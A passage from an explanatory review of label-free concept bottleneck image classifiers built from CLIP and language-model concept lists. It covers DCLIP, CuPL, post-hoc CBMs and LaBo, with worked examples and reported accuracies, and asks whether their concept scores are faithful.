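# Label-free concept bottleneck models built from CLIP and language-model concept lists

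## Concept bottlenecks, CLIP and the cost of concept labels (2020 to 2021)

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that first scores an image on a list of named properties, called concepts, such as "long beak" or "striped wings". It then predicts the class from those scores alone. The scores are the bottleneck because any information that affects the prediction has to pass through them, so a person who reads them should be able to see what the prediction is based on.

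The first concept bottleneck models (CBMs) needed people to label which concepts each training image showed. Since 2022 researchers have built many CBMs without such labels. A language model writes the list of concepts, and CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with texts, scores each image against those concepts. These "label-free" models can classify about as well as ordinary networks. It is much less clear whether a score called "long beak" has anything to do with beaks, and high accuracy is weak evidence that it does.

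### Reading a decision and correcting it

The modern form of the idea comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which revived an approach that others had tried on faces and animals around 2009. The paper writes the model as f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into k concept scores and f turns those scores into a class. An ordinary deep network is easy to convert into such a model. One resizes a layer to have one neuron per concept, then adds a term to the training loss that penalises differences between each neuron's output and the human label for its concept.

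A concept bottleneck model might distinguish yellow-billed from black-billed cuckoos using three concepts: "yellow bill", "black bill" and "white belly". It scores each concept in a photograph, then can use a weighted sum of the scores to choose the species. The yellow-billed total could be 3 × "yellow bill" + 1 × "white belly", and the black-billed total 3 × "black bill" + 1 × "white belly". If a yellow-billed cuckoo photographed in deep shade gets concept scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the totals are 1.5 and 3.0, so the model wrongly predicts a black-billed cuckoo.

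A person can see that the score for "black bill" decided the answer. If they notice that the bill is yellow, they can set "yellow bill" to 1 and "black bill" to 0. The totals become 3.9 and 0.9, which corrects the answer without any retraining. The design is meant to let people both understand a prediction and correct it through its concepts, and every later claim that a CBM is interpretable relies on at least one of these abilities.

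Koh and colleagues tested both on bird photographs and on knee X-rays, where the task was to grade osteoarthritis and the concepts were ten clinical signs such as bone spurs. They measured task accuracy, which is how often the final prediction is right, and concept accuracy, which is how well the concept scores agree with the true concept labels, averaged over concepts. On the birds, an ordinary network got 17.5% of species wrong and the best CBM got 19.9% wrong. About 3% of that CBM's concept predictions were wrong. This is a little less impressive than it looks, because about nine in ten concept labels were "absent", so a model that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about a tenth of the time. It is still well below the 9% error of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recover the same concepts from the finished ordinary network.

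Correcting the predicted concepts also made the model more accurate. On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts with the radiologists' values cut the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

How well correction worked depended on the training scheme. In the independent scheme, f learns from the true concept labels. In the sequential scheme, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. The joint scheme trains both at once, with a weight that sets how much the concepts count relative to the task. The joint model was the most accurate on birds, where the other two got about 24% of species wrong. But when Koh and colleagues set the concept weight very low on the X-rays, giving the joint model the true concept values made its grades slightly worse. Its neurons were still named after clinical signs, but their values no longer matched those signs.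 Koh and colleagues concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy together were not enough to predict how well correction would work.

### Why labels were the obstacle

Koh and colleagues' method needs training images with concept labels, which they list as a drawback. Their bird photographs came from the standard CUB dataset. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes 11,788 images of 200 species, with each image labelled for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups (belly colour alone has 15 options). Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, answered 28 questions for every image, giving about 330,000 answers and 3.7 million attribute values for a fairly small dataset.

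The answers were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half the images of a crow species were annotated with black wings, every image of that species got the label. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112. Most later work on CBMs uses this version. Because the labels describe species, a photograph may not show every feature it is labeled with.

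Few other image collections have comparable concept labels. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that dense concept labels for the task at hand are rarely available in practice. ImageNet, the usual benchmark for general image classification, has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Labelling them at CUB's rate of 28 questions an image would take about 36 million answers, and someone would first have to write questions that make sense for classes as different as teapots and terriers. Medical labels cost more per answer because they need radiologists.

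When a dataset has no concept labels, a model can learn the concepts from another dataset that has them, but the concepts may look different in the new images. The label-free approach uses CLIP instead of a second labeled dataset.

### How CLIP scores a text against an image

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and one that does the same for a text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, contrastive training compares every image with every text, then adjusts both networks to make the embeddings of the N true pairs more similar and those of the N² − N mismatched pairs less similar. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which required about a billion comparisons.

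CLIP measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries if both are first scaled to length 1. Zero-shot classification, which needs no training examples, compares an image with one text per class, usually "a photo of a {class}", and picks the class whose text is most similar. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities by multiplying each one by a scale factor, taking the exponential, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Radford and colleagues learned the scale factor during training but capped it at 100.

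Suppose an image of a cardinal has the embedding (0.60, 0.80, 0) and is compared with three texts. The numbers are invented and real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The first text has the embedding (0.45, 0, 0.89), so its cosine with the image is 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0 + 0 × 0.89 = 0.27.

| Text | Embedding | Cosine | × 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
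| a photo of a cardinal | (0.45, 0, 0.89) | 0.27 | 27 | 88.0% |
| a photo of a blue jay | (0.15, 0.20, 0.97) | 0.25 | 25 | 11.9% |
| a photo of a school bus | (0.20, 0.10, 0.97) | 0.20 | 20 | 0.1% |

The cosines are close together, and the factor of 100 turns a lead of 0.02 into a confident answer. If three concepts, say "a red crest", "a thick orange beak" and "yellow wheels", replace the class names and the cosines stay the same, the image scores 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20 for them. These numbers are usable as concept scores, but there is no value above which a crest counts as present, and "yellow wheels" scores about three quarters as high as "a red crest" even though the picture contains no wheels. With the texts fixed, each score is a weighted sum of the entries of the image embedding, so CLIP concept scores add no information to the embedding.

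CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its labelled examples, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all 1.28 million. Using "a photo of a {class}" instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 different wordings added another 3.5. The wording mattered partly because class names can be ambiguous ("boxer" could be a dog or an athlete) and partly because CLIP's training texts were mostly full sentences rather than single words.

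CLIP was weaker on finer distinctions. On datasets of flower species and aircraft models, it scored more than 10 points below a simple classifier trained on ResNet-50's features, and it did poorly at counting objects in synthetic scenes. Concepts are often details of this sort, such as the shape of a petal or the number of engines. CLIP's training objective also matches whole captions to whole images, so it doesn't directly train the model to link the text "long beak" to the beak in a photograph. The text will match photographs of herons in any case, because people mention beaks when they write about herons.

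### Two substitutions

Label-free CBMs start from a backbone, a pretrained network that turns the image into a vector of activations and usually stays frozen. A concept layer maps the activations to one score per concept, and a final layer, usually linear and sparse, maps the scores to classes. This approach replaces two human contributions. A language model such as GPT-3 proposes the concepts, which Koh and colleagues had taken from birders and radiologists. CLIP scores the images for each concept, replacing the labels that Mechanical Turk workers gave after looking at the pictures. In some designs the CLIP similarity is the concept score. In others it serves as a surrogate for the human label, and the concept layer of a different backbone learns to reproduce it. People still supply the class labels unless the model is zero-shot.

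The language model never sees the images, and CLIP returns a similarity for any text, even text that describes nothing visible, so neither replacement confirms that a concept appears in the images. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) notes that a common partial remedy is to use CLIP to discard generated concepts that do not fit the image, but that this cannot guarantee that the remaining concepts relate to meaningful features of the image.

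Measuring concept accuracy also requires concept labels. Koh and colleagues could report concept accuracy because they had these labels, but most datasets lack them, which leaves only task accuracy to report.

### Leakage, and what accuracy leaves open

Leakage is class information that concept scores carry beyond what the named concepts express. It lets the final layer be more accurate than the concepts alone would allow, but nobody can tell why by looking at the scores.

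*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then predicted whether each digit was odd or even from those two scores alone. Both concepts are false for every image, so its accuracy should have been about 50%, but it was 69%. The scores vary by degree, and a digit that looks a bit like a 4 scores higher on "is a 4" than one that looks nothing like it. Together, the two scores therefore give information about where an image lies relative to the others, which helps predict whether the digit is odd or even. CLIP similarities also vary by degree.

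Gaps in the concept list make leakage worse, and a list that a language model wrote from class names will rarely be complete. In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model only two of the three independent concepts that determined the class. A classifier that uses the true values of those two concepts can score 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because it encoded the third concept in its scores for the other two.

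Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, make the definition of leakage exact using mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another. Leakage is present when the learned score gives more information about the class than the true concept does, or more about another concept than the true concepts give about each other. They also describe how leakage affects the second promise. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, with tumour grade as one of its concepts. If the right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept covers, training may push that information into the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also overwrites the information about spread, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to grade.

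So a CBM with high task accuracy leaves at least three things open, and they need different tests.

A concept's score should be high when the property is in the image and low when it is not. Concept accuracy measures this if the labels are reliable. Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness by this alone, calling a concept layer faithful if its outputs on images from the task are as close as possible to the true concept labels. In this report, faithfulness also requires the decision to depend on those concepts. Tests often cover only one of the two requirements.

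A model may detect beaks well without using them to classify birds, relying instead on other information that leaked into the concept scores. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) count this as one of two separate ways in which the promise of a readable decision can fail. One test is to edit the scores and see how the prediction changes. Another is to check how accurate a classifier could be with only the true concepts.

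The other failure that Saralajew and colleagues describe is a concept score that agrees with the labels but measures something other than the concept it is named after. This failure is the hardest to see. With the species-level CUB labels, a model that recognises the species can predict all 112 concepts correctly without any evidence from the beak or the wing. Its score for "curved beak" would then be a score for certain species, and correcting it after looking at the beak would not have the effect a person expects. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) has early evidence that this happens. It used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a score, and found that the score for "wing pattern" drew on the whole bird, while the score for "leg colour" in its example image did not draw on the leg at all. Saliency maps are imperfect, but these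 models were trained on human concept labels and their concept accuracy looked excellent.

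## Classifying images by generated descriptions (2022)

The simplest way to make the two substitutions needs no training. *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (Menon and Vondrick, 2022) keeps CLIP's zero-shot procedure but compares each image with several descriptions of a class instead of one text that names it. Later papers call the method DCLIP.

### Scoring a class by its features

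DCLIP first prompts GPT-3, a language model, with the question "What are useful features for distinguishing a {category name} in a photo?" and the start of an answer, which ends in a hyphen so that GPT-3 continues with a bulleted list. The prompt also includes one or two completed examples, such as a list for "lemur" that includes "long tail" and "large eyes", to make the format more reliable. Each bullet becomes a descriptor, a short phrase about how the class looks.

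A template then joins each descriptor to the class name, giving prompts such as "cardinal, which has a red crest". Menon and Vondrick kept the class name in the prompt because many descriptors only make sense relative to a class. For example, a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail".

Finally, CLIP compares the image with every prompt, and the score of a class is the mean similarity over its prompts:

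s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) × Σ φ(d, x), summed over the descriptors d in D(c)

Here x is the image, c a class, D(c) the list of descriptors for that class, |D(c)| the length of the list and φ(d, x) the CLIP similarity between the image and the prompt containing d. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Because the similarities are added, a class can still score highest when one of its features is out of view. Dividing by the length of the list keeps classes with long lists from having an advantage.

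Suppose the image shows a cardinal, and there are two classes with three descriptors each. The similarities are invented.

| Prompt | Similarity | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| cardinal, which has a red crest | 0.31 | |
| cardinal, which has a thick orange beak | 0.29 | |
| cardinal, which has a black face | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| blue jay, which has a blue crest | 0.26 | |
| blue jay, which has black bars on its wings | 0.25 | |
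| blue jay, which has a white chest | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The model labels the image "cardinal", and the rows show why. The red crest contributed most and the black face least. Menon and Vondrick call the model "explainable by construction" for this reason. They write that we can know that an image got the label "tiger" because the model "saw its stripes rather than its tail". The rows also show why the model rejected a class. Plain CLIP mistook an airliner for an albatross, but DCLIP got it right, which Menon and Vondrick attribute to the low scores of the albatross descriptors.

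Viewed as a concept bottleneck, DCLIP has a concept layer made of CLIP similarities and a final layer with fixed weights. For each class, these weights are equal for the class's own descriptors and zero for all others.

### How much accuracy the descriptors add

Menon and Vondrick tested the method on eight datasets. These were ImageNet, a newer ImageNet test set, the CUB bird images, and collections of satellite images, scenes, food, pets and textures. With the smallest of their four CLIP models, accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points on average. It rose from 58.5% to 63.0% on ImageNet and from 43.8% to 48.9% on the satellite images. On CUB it rose only from 52.0% to 52.6%, although one would expect a list of visual features to help most with bird species.

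Much of the gain comes from a weak baseline, because plain CLIP was given only class names in this comparison. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) named Menon and Vondrick's method DCLIP and repeated the comparison with "A photo of a" before the class name for both methods. Plain CLIP then reached 62.0% on ImageNet and DCLIP 63.1%, and the average gain over the eight datasets shrank to 1.2 points. In a stricter comparison in Menon and Vondrick's appendix, both methods use the 80 ImageNet templates that came with CLIP, and the descriptors add between 0.28 and 0.47 points.

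The wording of the descriptors affects accuracy. Menon and Vondrick found that dictionary definitions from Wiktionary did worse than the class name alone, and that lists from small language models could also lower accuracy. These results are limited evidence that CLIP matches the described properties, because a long definition can pull a prompt's embedding away from the class even if CLIP matches none of them.

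Menon and Vondrick's best evidence that descriptors carry information comes from two things that became famous after OpenAI had trained CLIP: the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and the word game Wordle. They mixed photographs of both into the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and ranked the images by their score for each. Ranking by descriptors retrieved every photograph of both, while ranking by name alone retrieved no Wordle images and a tenth of the *Ever Given* ones. The names can't have helped much, so the descriptions must have, though two categories are a very small sample.

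Menon and Vondrick also edited the descriptors to correct a bias. GPT-3's list for "wedding" included a groom in a tuxedo, and both CLIP and DCLIP recognised Western weddings far better than others. They wrote versions of the list for West African, Chinese, Japanese and North Indian weddings, replacing "tuxedo" with "dashiki", for example, and counted an image as a wedding if any version scored higher than all the other classes. Accuracy on the non-Western photographs rose considerably. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because using five lists gave "wedding" more chances to score highest.

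### Full sentences instead of features

A month earlier, *What does a platypus look like?* (Pratt, Covert and colleagues, 2022) had introduced CuPL ("Customized Prompts via Language models"), a similar method designed for accuracy. It sends GPT-3 a few hand-written requests per class, such as "Describe what a platypus looks like", and uses each answer whole as a CLIP prompt. One of the sentences for tree frogs is "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes." For ImageNet, Pratt and colleagues wrote five requests and sampled ten answers to each, giving 50 sentences per class. They set GPT-3's temperature, which controls how varied its output is, close to 1 so that the ten answers would differ.

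CuPL averages the prompt embeddings of a class, rescales the average to length 1 and takes its cosine with the image embedding. DCLIP takes the cosine of each prompt embedding with the image embedding and averages the cosines. The two calculations are nearly the same. If the image embedding e and the prompt embeddings t₁ to tₙ all have length 1, each cosine is a dot product e·tᵢ, and the mean of these equals e·m, where m is the mean of the prompt embeddings. So DCLIP also compares the image with a single vector per class. The difference is that CuPL divides e·m by the length of m, which raises the score of classes whose prompts differ a lot from one another.

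Both methods' scores split into one term per prompt, so DCLIP's claim to be easier to explain rests on the text of its prompts. A term for "a red crest" concerns one property, while a term for a whole sentence may mix several. Pratt and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of DCLIP but suspect that its strict format also lowers its accuracy.

CuPL was tested on 15 datasets with a larger CLIP model, against templates that OpenAI's researchers had written by hand for each dataset. It was more accurate on all 15, by 1.4 points on average. On ImageNet, CuPL reached 76.69%, the templates 75.54% and DCLIP 75.00%. The largest gain was 6.5 points, on textures, and on several datasets the gain was under half a point. A simpler version that used the same three requests for every dataset did better than the templates on 13 datasets and worse on photographs of cars and on aerial scenes.

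Pratt and colleagues also tested whether the sentences change which parts of an image matter for classification. They measured each region's contribution with Shapley values, a game-theory method that divides the credit for a result among its contributors. CuPL's sentences for the Schipperke, a small black dog, mention its tail ten times. The tail mattered a good deal for telling the Schipperke from a similar breed with these sentences, but hardly at all with the standard templates. Across a set of ImageNet classes with outlined body parts, the parts that the sentences mentioned most often also gained the most importance.

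This is evidence that the text has an effect, but it doesn't show that CLIP compares the tail in the photograph with the tail described in the sentence. The standard templates mention no body parts, so any sentence about tails, even a wrong one, might have increased the weight on the tail.

### The class name in every prompt

Every DCLIP prompt contains the class name, and so do CuPL's sentences. CLIP can match "cardinal, which has a red crest" to a photograph of a cardinal because of the word "cardinal". The prompt's wording therefore leaks class information into the score, without any training.

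Suppose the two birds in the invented example swap descriptors. "Cardinal, which has a blue crest" might score 0.28 and the other two cardinal prompts 0.27 and 0.26, for a mean of 0.27. The blue jay prompts, such as "Blue jay, which has a red crest", might average 0.25. The model would still predict "cardinal", but its explanation would now include a blue crest, which the bird does not have.

Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran this test on CUB in *PEEB*, replacing each descriptor with one from an arbitrary other class. DCLIP's accuracy fell from 53.78% to 52.88%. When they kept the correct descriptors but removed the class names, accuracy was 5.89%. With neither class names nor correct descriptors, it was 0.59%, about chance for 200 species. Correct descriptors therefore added about five points without class names and less than one point with them.

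Pham and colleagues also replaced the common names with scientific ones, such as "Passerina ciris" for "Painted Bunting". The descriptors were unchanged, but accuracy on CUB fell to 7.66%. A person who knew no Latin could still have used the descriptions, but CLIP apparently needed a name that appeared often in its training captions.

In an earlier test on everyday objects, Buettner and Kovashka (2023), in *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models*, replaced every class name in DCLIP-style prompts with "an object" and concluded that describing classes by their attributes alone is ineffective. They also found CLIP largely insensitive to what the adjectives meant. Longer texts also depend on the class name. *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) gave CLIP encyclopedia text about each class, which raised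 accuracy when the class name came first and lowered it a lot when a general word such as "bird" replaced the name.

The widest comparison comes from Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024), in *Real Classification by Description*. They had a language model replace each class name with a general word, then searched the text for any spellings it had missed. They tested short descriptors in DCLIP's style and longer free-form sentences on six datasets. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the larger CLIP model that Pratt and colleagues also used:

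| Dataset | Name only | Name and short descriptors | Short descriptors, no name | Longer sentences, no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 65.6 | 70.1 | 5.5 | 26.5 |
| Pets | 87.9 | 93.4 | 17.1 | 49.0 |
| Cars | 72.1 | 72.9 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| Birds (CUB) | 62.6 | 63.7 | 3.6 | 19.8 |
| Flowers | 72.3 | 75.8 | 5.6 | 24.4 |
| Food | 78.7 | 84.7 | 40.4 | 65.0 |

Food is the exception, perhaps because a description of a dish tends to list ingredients, and CLIP knows those by name.

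Removing the name is a harsh test of DCLIP, and it is open to two objections. First, Menon and Vondrick wrote their prompts assuming the name would give "long tail" a scale, so the descriptors may work better with the name than without it. The swap test avoids this problem, at least for birds, because it keeps the name. Second, the lists may be too vague for anyone to identify a species from them, in which case the problem is GPT-3's output.

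Baron and colleagues ran a test that bears on this second reply. GPT-4 wrote one correct description of a bird's part and five wrong ones that differed only in the attribute, such as red, green or purple wings, and CLIP had to pick the one that fitted the photograph. CLIP was right 33% of the time on average, and 15% of the time for beak shape, where guessing would give 17%. GPT-4's vision model, given the same choices, averaged between 72% and 81% for colour, shape and size, so the right answer was usually visible and much of the fault lies in CLIP's matching.

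The DCLIP explanation is therefore hard to defend for fine-grained classes. The descriptor scores do add up to the class score, as Menon and Vondrick say, but most of each score seems to come from the class name. Roth and colleagues found another sign of this when they scored each class by its best-fitting descriptor instead of the mean over all its descriptors. If CLIP recognised features, one well-matched feature should be enough, but average accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP. Menon and Vondrick had seen the same drop and read it as a sign that several justifications together are better than one. Taking the maximum also makes a score more sensitive to a single odd prompt, so this result alone is not conclusive. Roth and colleagues later showed that random words do about as well as descriptors, which a later section covers.

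### Descriptors chosen with feedback from images

GPT-3 writes its lists without seeing a picture and without considering which other classes CLIP is likely to confuse with the one it is describing. Han, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Visual Explainers*, tried to fix both problems with a procedure modelled on evolution. A language model writes a first set of descriptors for groups of similar classes. CLIP classifies labelled images with them, and the language model receives the accuracy and a list of the classes that CLIP confuses most. It then discards the descriptors it judges least useful, writes several alternative sets of replacements and combines the best parts of those sets. The set with the highest accuracy goes into the next round, along with a record of which changes helped and which hurt.

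Han and colleagues report that the final lists beat earlier description methods on nine datasets and also help CLIP models with other backbones. But the procedure keeps descriptors because they raise accuracy, without checking whether they are true of the class. It also needs labelled images, and not needing them was part of DCLIP's appeal.

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, put the class name in exactly one prompt per class and used bare descriptors, such as "crispy brown crust", for the other prompts. A weight sets how much the name counts relative to the descriptors. Random text should then bring no gain, because there are no longer several slightly different copies of the name to average over.

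They also changed how a class gets its descriptors. For each test image, CLIP first picks a few candidate classes by name. The method then uses a few labelled images per class to measure how strongly, on average, each descriptor in a common pool matches each candidate. Each candidate gets the descriptors that match its own images better than they match the other candidates' images. For example, "sailing through the air" would help to separate an albatross from a penguin, unlike "is a seabird", which applies to both.

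Accuracy on ImageNet was 62.57% with at most five descriptors per class chosen this way, against 61.99% with up to 13 that GPT-3 had written for the class. On CUB it was 53.80% against 51.79%. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. These gains are a fair indication of how much careful selection could improve classification with CLIP's whole-image scores by then.

Sammani and Deligiannis (2024) tried to match descriptions to parts of the image in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*. They pooled 4,229 name-free descriptors for ImageNet and split the main object in each photograph into parts. They then marked one part at a time, for example with a red circle, and used CLIP to choose the descriptor that fitted it. They report gains of up to 3.75% in zero-shot accuracy.

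Pham and colleagues' own classifier, PEEB, uses no class names. It detects 12 parts of a bird and compares each with a GPT-4 description of that part. Its accuracy on CUB was 64.33%, which fell to 0.88% when its descriptions were shuffled, so its answers depend on the text. However, PEEB was trained on about 290,000 bird photographs that included the CUB species. It may have learned to treat some full descriptions as names for species, which would produce the same result in the shuffling test.

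Selecting descriptors by images has a similar limit. Ma and colleagues' rule keeps a descriptor if its CLIP score separates one class from its neighbours in the sample images. "Sailing through the air" could pass because albatross photographs contain a lot of sky, and it would pass just as easily for an albatross standing on a cliff with enough sky behind it.

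## Bottlenecks built inside CLIP's embedding space (2022 to 2023)

DCLIP gives every descriptor of a class the same weight, even if CLIP's score for that descriptor doesn't help recognise the class. The next step was to learn the weights from images with class labels. The concept scores still come directly from a frozen backbone, and a final layer learns how much each score should count towards each class.

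Most of DCLIP's accuracy came from including the class name in its prompts. A trained final layer makes the class name unnecessary because it learns from class labels how to predict the class from the concept scores. However, this training can give weight to any score that helps predict the class, whether or not the score tracks the named property.

### Concept vectors added to a finished network

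*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) converts trained networks into bottleneck models called PCBMs. A PCBM leaves the backbone unchanged and adds a set of concept vectors and a small classifier. A concept vector is a direction in the backbone's activation space along which a concept, such as "stripes", is supposed to become stronger.

Concept vectors can come from example images. For each concept, Yuksekgonul and colleagues passed 50 images that show it and 50 that don't through the backbone. They then trained a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin, and used the vector perpendicular to that boundary as the concept vector. The example images can come from a different dataset than the task, although concepts may look different there. The researchers took 170 concepts for everyday photographs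 from Broden, a collection of images labeled with objects, scenes and textures, and eight clinical signs for skin lesions from a dermatology dataset.

Reading concepts off a finished network is less precise than training the network to predict them, but it needs fewer labels. Koh and colleagues found this loss of precision on both X-rays and birds. On the X-rays, the correlation with the radiologists' values was 0.72 instead of 0.84. On the CUB birds, an ordinary CBM with the same frozen backbone and labels for every training image reached 62.9% accuracy and the PCBM reached 58.8%, but the CBM needed about 20 times as many annotations to match the PCBM.

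The other source of concept vectors is CLIP, which needs no example images. CLIP embeds texts and images in the same space, so the embedding of the word "stripes" can itself serve as the concept vector. Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up each class name in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and collected its parts, properties, materials and broader categories, such as "whiskers" and "sharp claws" for a cat. Later builders mostly replaced ConceptNet with GPT-3. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* that text vectors only work if the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder, because other networks' activations lie in a different space.

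Both kinds of vector enter the same formula. If f(x) is the backbone's embedding of image x and cᵢ is the vector for concept i, the concept score is

scoreᵢ(x) = ⟨f(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖²

The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors, and the denominator is the squared length of the concept vector. When both vectors have length 1, the score is the CLIP similarity. The formula computes each score separately, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe it as projecting the embedding onto the space that the concept vectors span. Concepts with similar vectors, such as "fur" and "soft fur", therefore get similar scores, and the final layer can put its weight on either.

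The final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of concept scores plus a constant. Training minimises the usual classification error plus a penalty on the weights w:

λ / (N_c K) × (α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂²)

Here N_c is the number of concepts, K the number of classes and λ the strength of the penalty. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂² the sum of their squares. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set α to 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty falls on the absolute weights. This drives many weights to exactly zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts. In one of their models, the largest weights for "rose" were on "flower", "thorns" and "red".

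### The hybrid and its residual

A PCBM loses accuracy when its concepts leave out something the task needs. For this case Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a hybrid, PCBM-h, which adds a residual term:

class scores = g(concept scores) + r(f(x))

The function g is the sparse final layer, and r is an ordinary linear classifier that uses the whole embedding. The researchers train g first, freeze it, and then fit r to correct g's errors.

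The table compares the original network, PCBMs with each kind of concept vector, and the hybrid. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, COCO-Stuff contains everyday scenes, and HAM10000 and ISIC contain images of skin lesions. Scores are accuracies for CIFAR and CUB and ranking measures for the rest, and a perfect score is always 1.

| Task | Original network | PCBM, example images | PCBM, text embeddings | Hybrid, example images |
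|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.833 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.600 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.755 | 0.768 |
| CUB | 0.612 | 0.588 | – | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | – | 0.962 |
| ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 | – | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues find it striking that eight clinical signs could match the original network on both skin datasets, but on ISIC the score fell from 0.821 to 0.736. On HAM10000 the backbone had already learned to separate malignant from benign lesions in that dataset, so almost any few directions in its activation space would probably have been enough for the diagnosis. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random concept vectors can also reach competitive accuracy, which a later section explains.

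The hybrid recovers nearly all the lost accuracy, but the concepts no longer account for the whole prediction. The weights on "flower", "thorns" and "red" are unchanged, and deleting the residual shows what the concepts alone would predict. With the residual in place, though, a reader can't tell from the weights whether the concepts decided the answer. On CIFAR-100 the hybrid was 16 points more accurate than the PCBM, so the residual must have changed the answer for at least 16 in every 100 test images.

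Yuksekgonul and colleagues reply that the residual mostly changes predictions when the concept part is unsure, and that these changes fix mistakes. This is reassuring for confident predictions, but the explanation is least complete for uncertain ones, where a person would most want it.

They also edited models to measure the drawback of adding a residual. In each of ten scenarios, all the training images of one class shared a misleading feature. For example, every table in the training images came with a dog, while the tables in the test images came with a cat. The edit set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining positive weights to keep their total the same. Across the ten scenarios, such edits raised the PCBM's average accuracy from 0.656 to 0.750. The hybrid's accuracy rose only from 0.657 to 0.713, probably because information about the misleading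 feature still got through the residual.

In a second test, 30 volunteers with a machine learning background saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for a class and deleted the ones that seemed irrelevant. They took about 34 seconds per model and raised the PCBM's accuracy on the affected class from 0.620 to 0.719. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 0.604. The hybrid gained almost as much as the PCBM (0.094 against 0.099), so the residual does not always make editing much less effective.

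The volunteers' result is the paper's best evidence that the concept names are meaningful, because people who chose concepts by name did better than chance. The result covers mostly objects and settings, which CLIP recognises well. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that CLIP is less reliable on specialised concepts such as "blue whitish veils", a sign of melanoma.

### Sentences from GPT-3 as concepts

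LaBo ("Language Guided Bottlenecks") takes its concepts from GPT-3. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 five prompts for each class, asking about its look, appearance, colour, pattern and shape, and collected 500 sentences in total per class. Each class took about five minutes and cost about 20 cents. For specialised datasets they added a general word to the class name, because without it GPT-3 described a bishop instead of the flower "bishop of Llandaff".

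A second language model, T5, splits the sentences into short concepts. For example, "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest". Yang and colleagues trained T5 on 500 examples they had split by hand. They then removed class names from the concepts by string matching.

LaBo keeps 50 of the resulting concepts per class by default. It chooses them by maximising a score for the whole set C_y that represents class y:

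F(C_y) = α × Σ D(c) + β × Σ max φ(c₁, c₂)

The first sum runs over the concepts c in the set and measures discriminability, meaning how strongly each concept is associated with only a few classes. To compute D(c), LaBo averages the CLIP similarity between the concept and the training images of each class, divides these averages by their total to get shares p, and adds up p × log p over the classes. Suppose "thick orange beak" has an average similarity of 0.30 with cardinals and 0.20 with each of two other classes. The shares are 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29, and D is −1.079. If "has feathers" has an average similarity of 0.26 with all three classes, the shares are equal and D is −1.099, so "thick orange beak" scores higher. The gap is small because CLIP similarities are close together.

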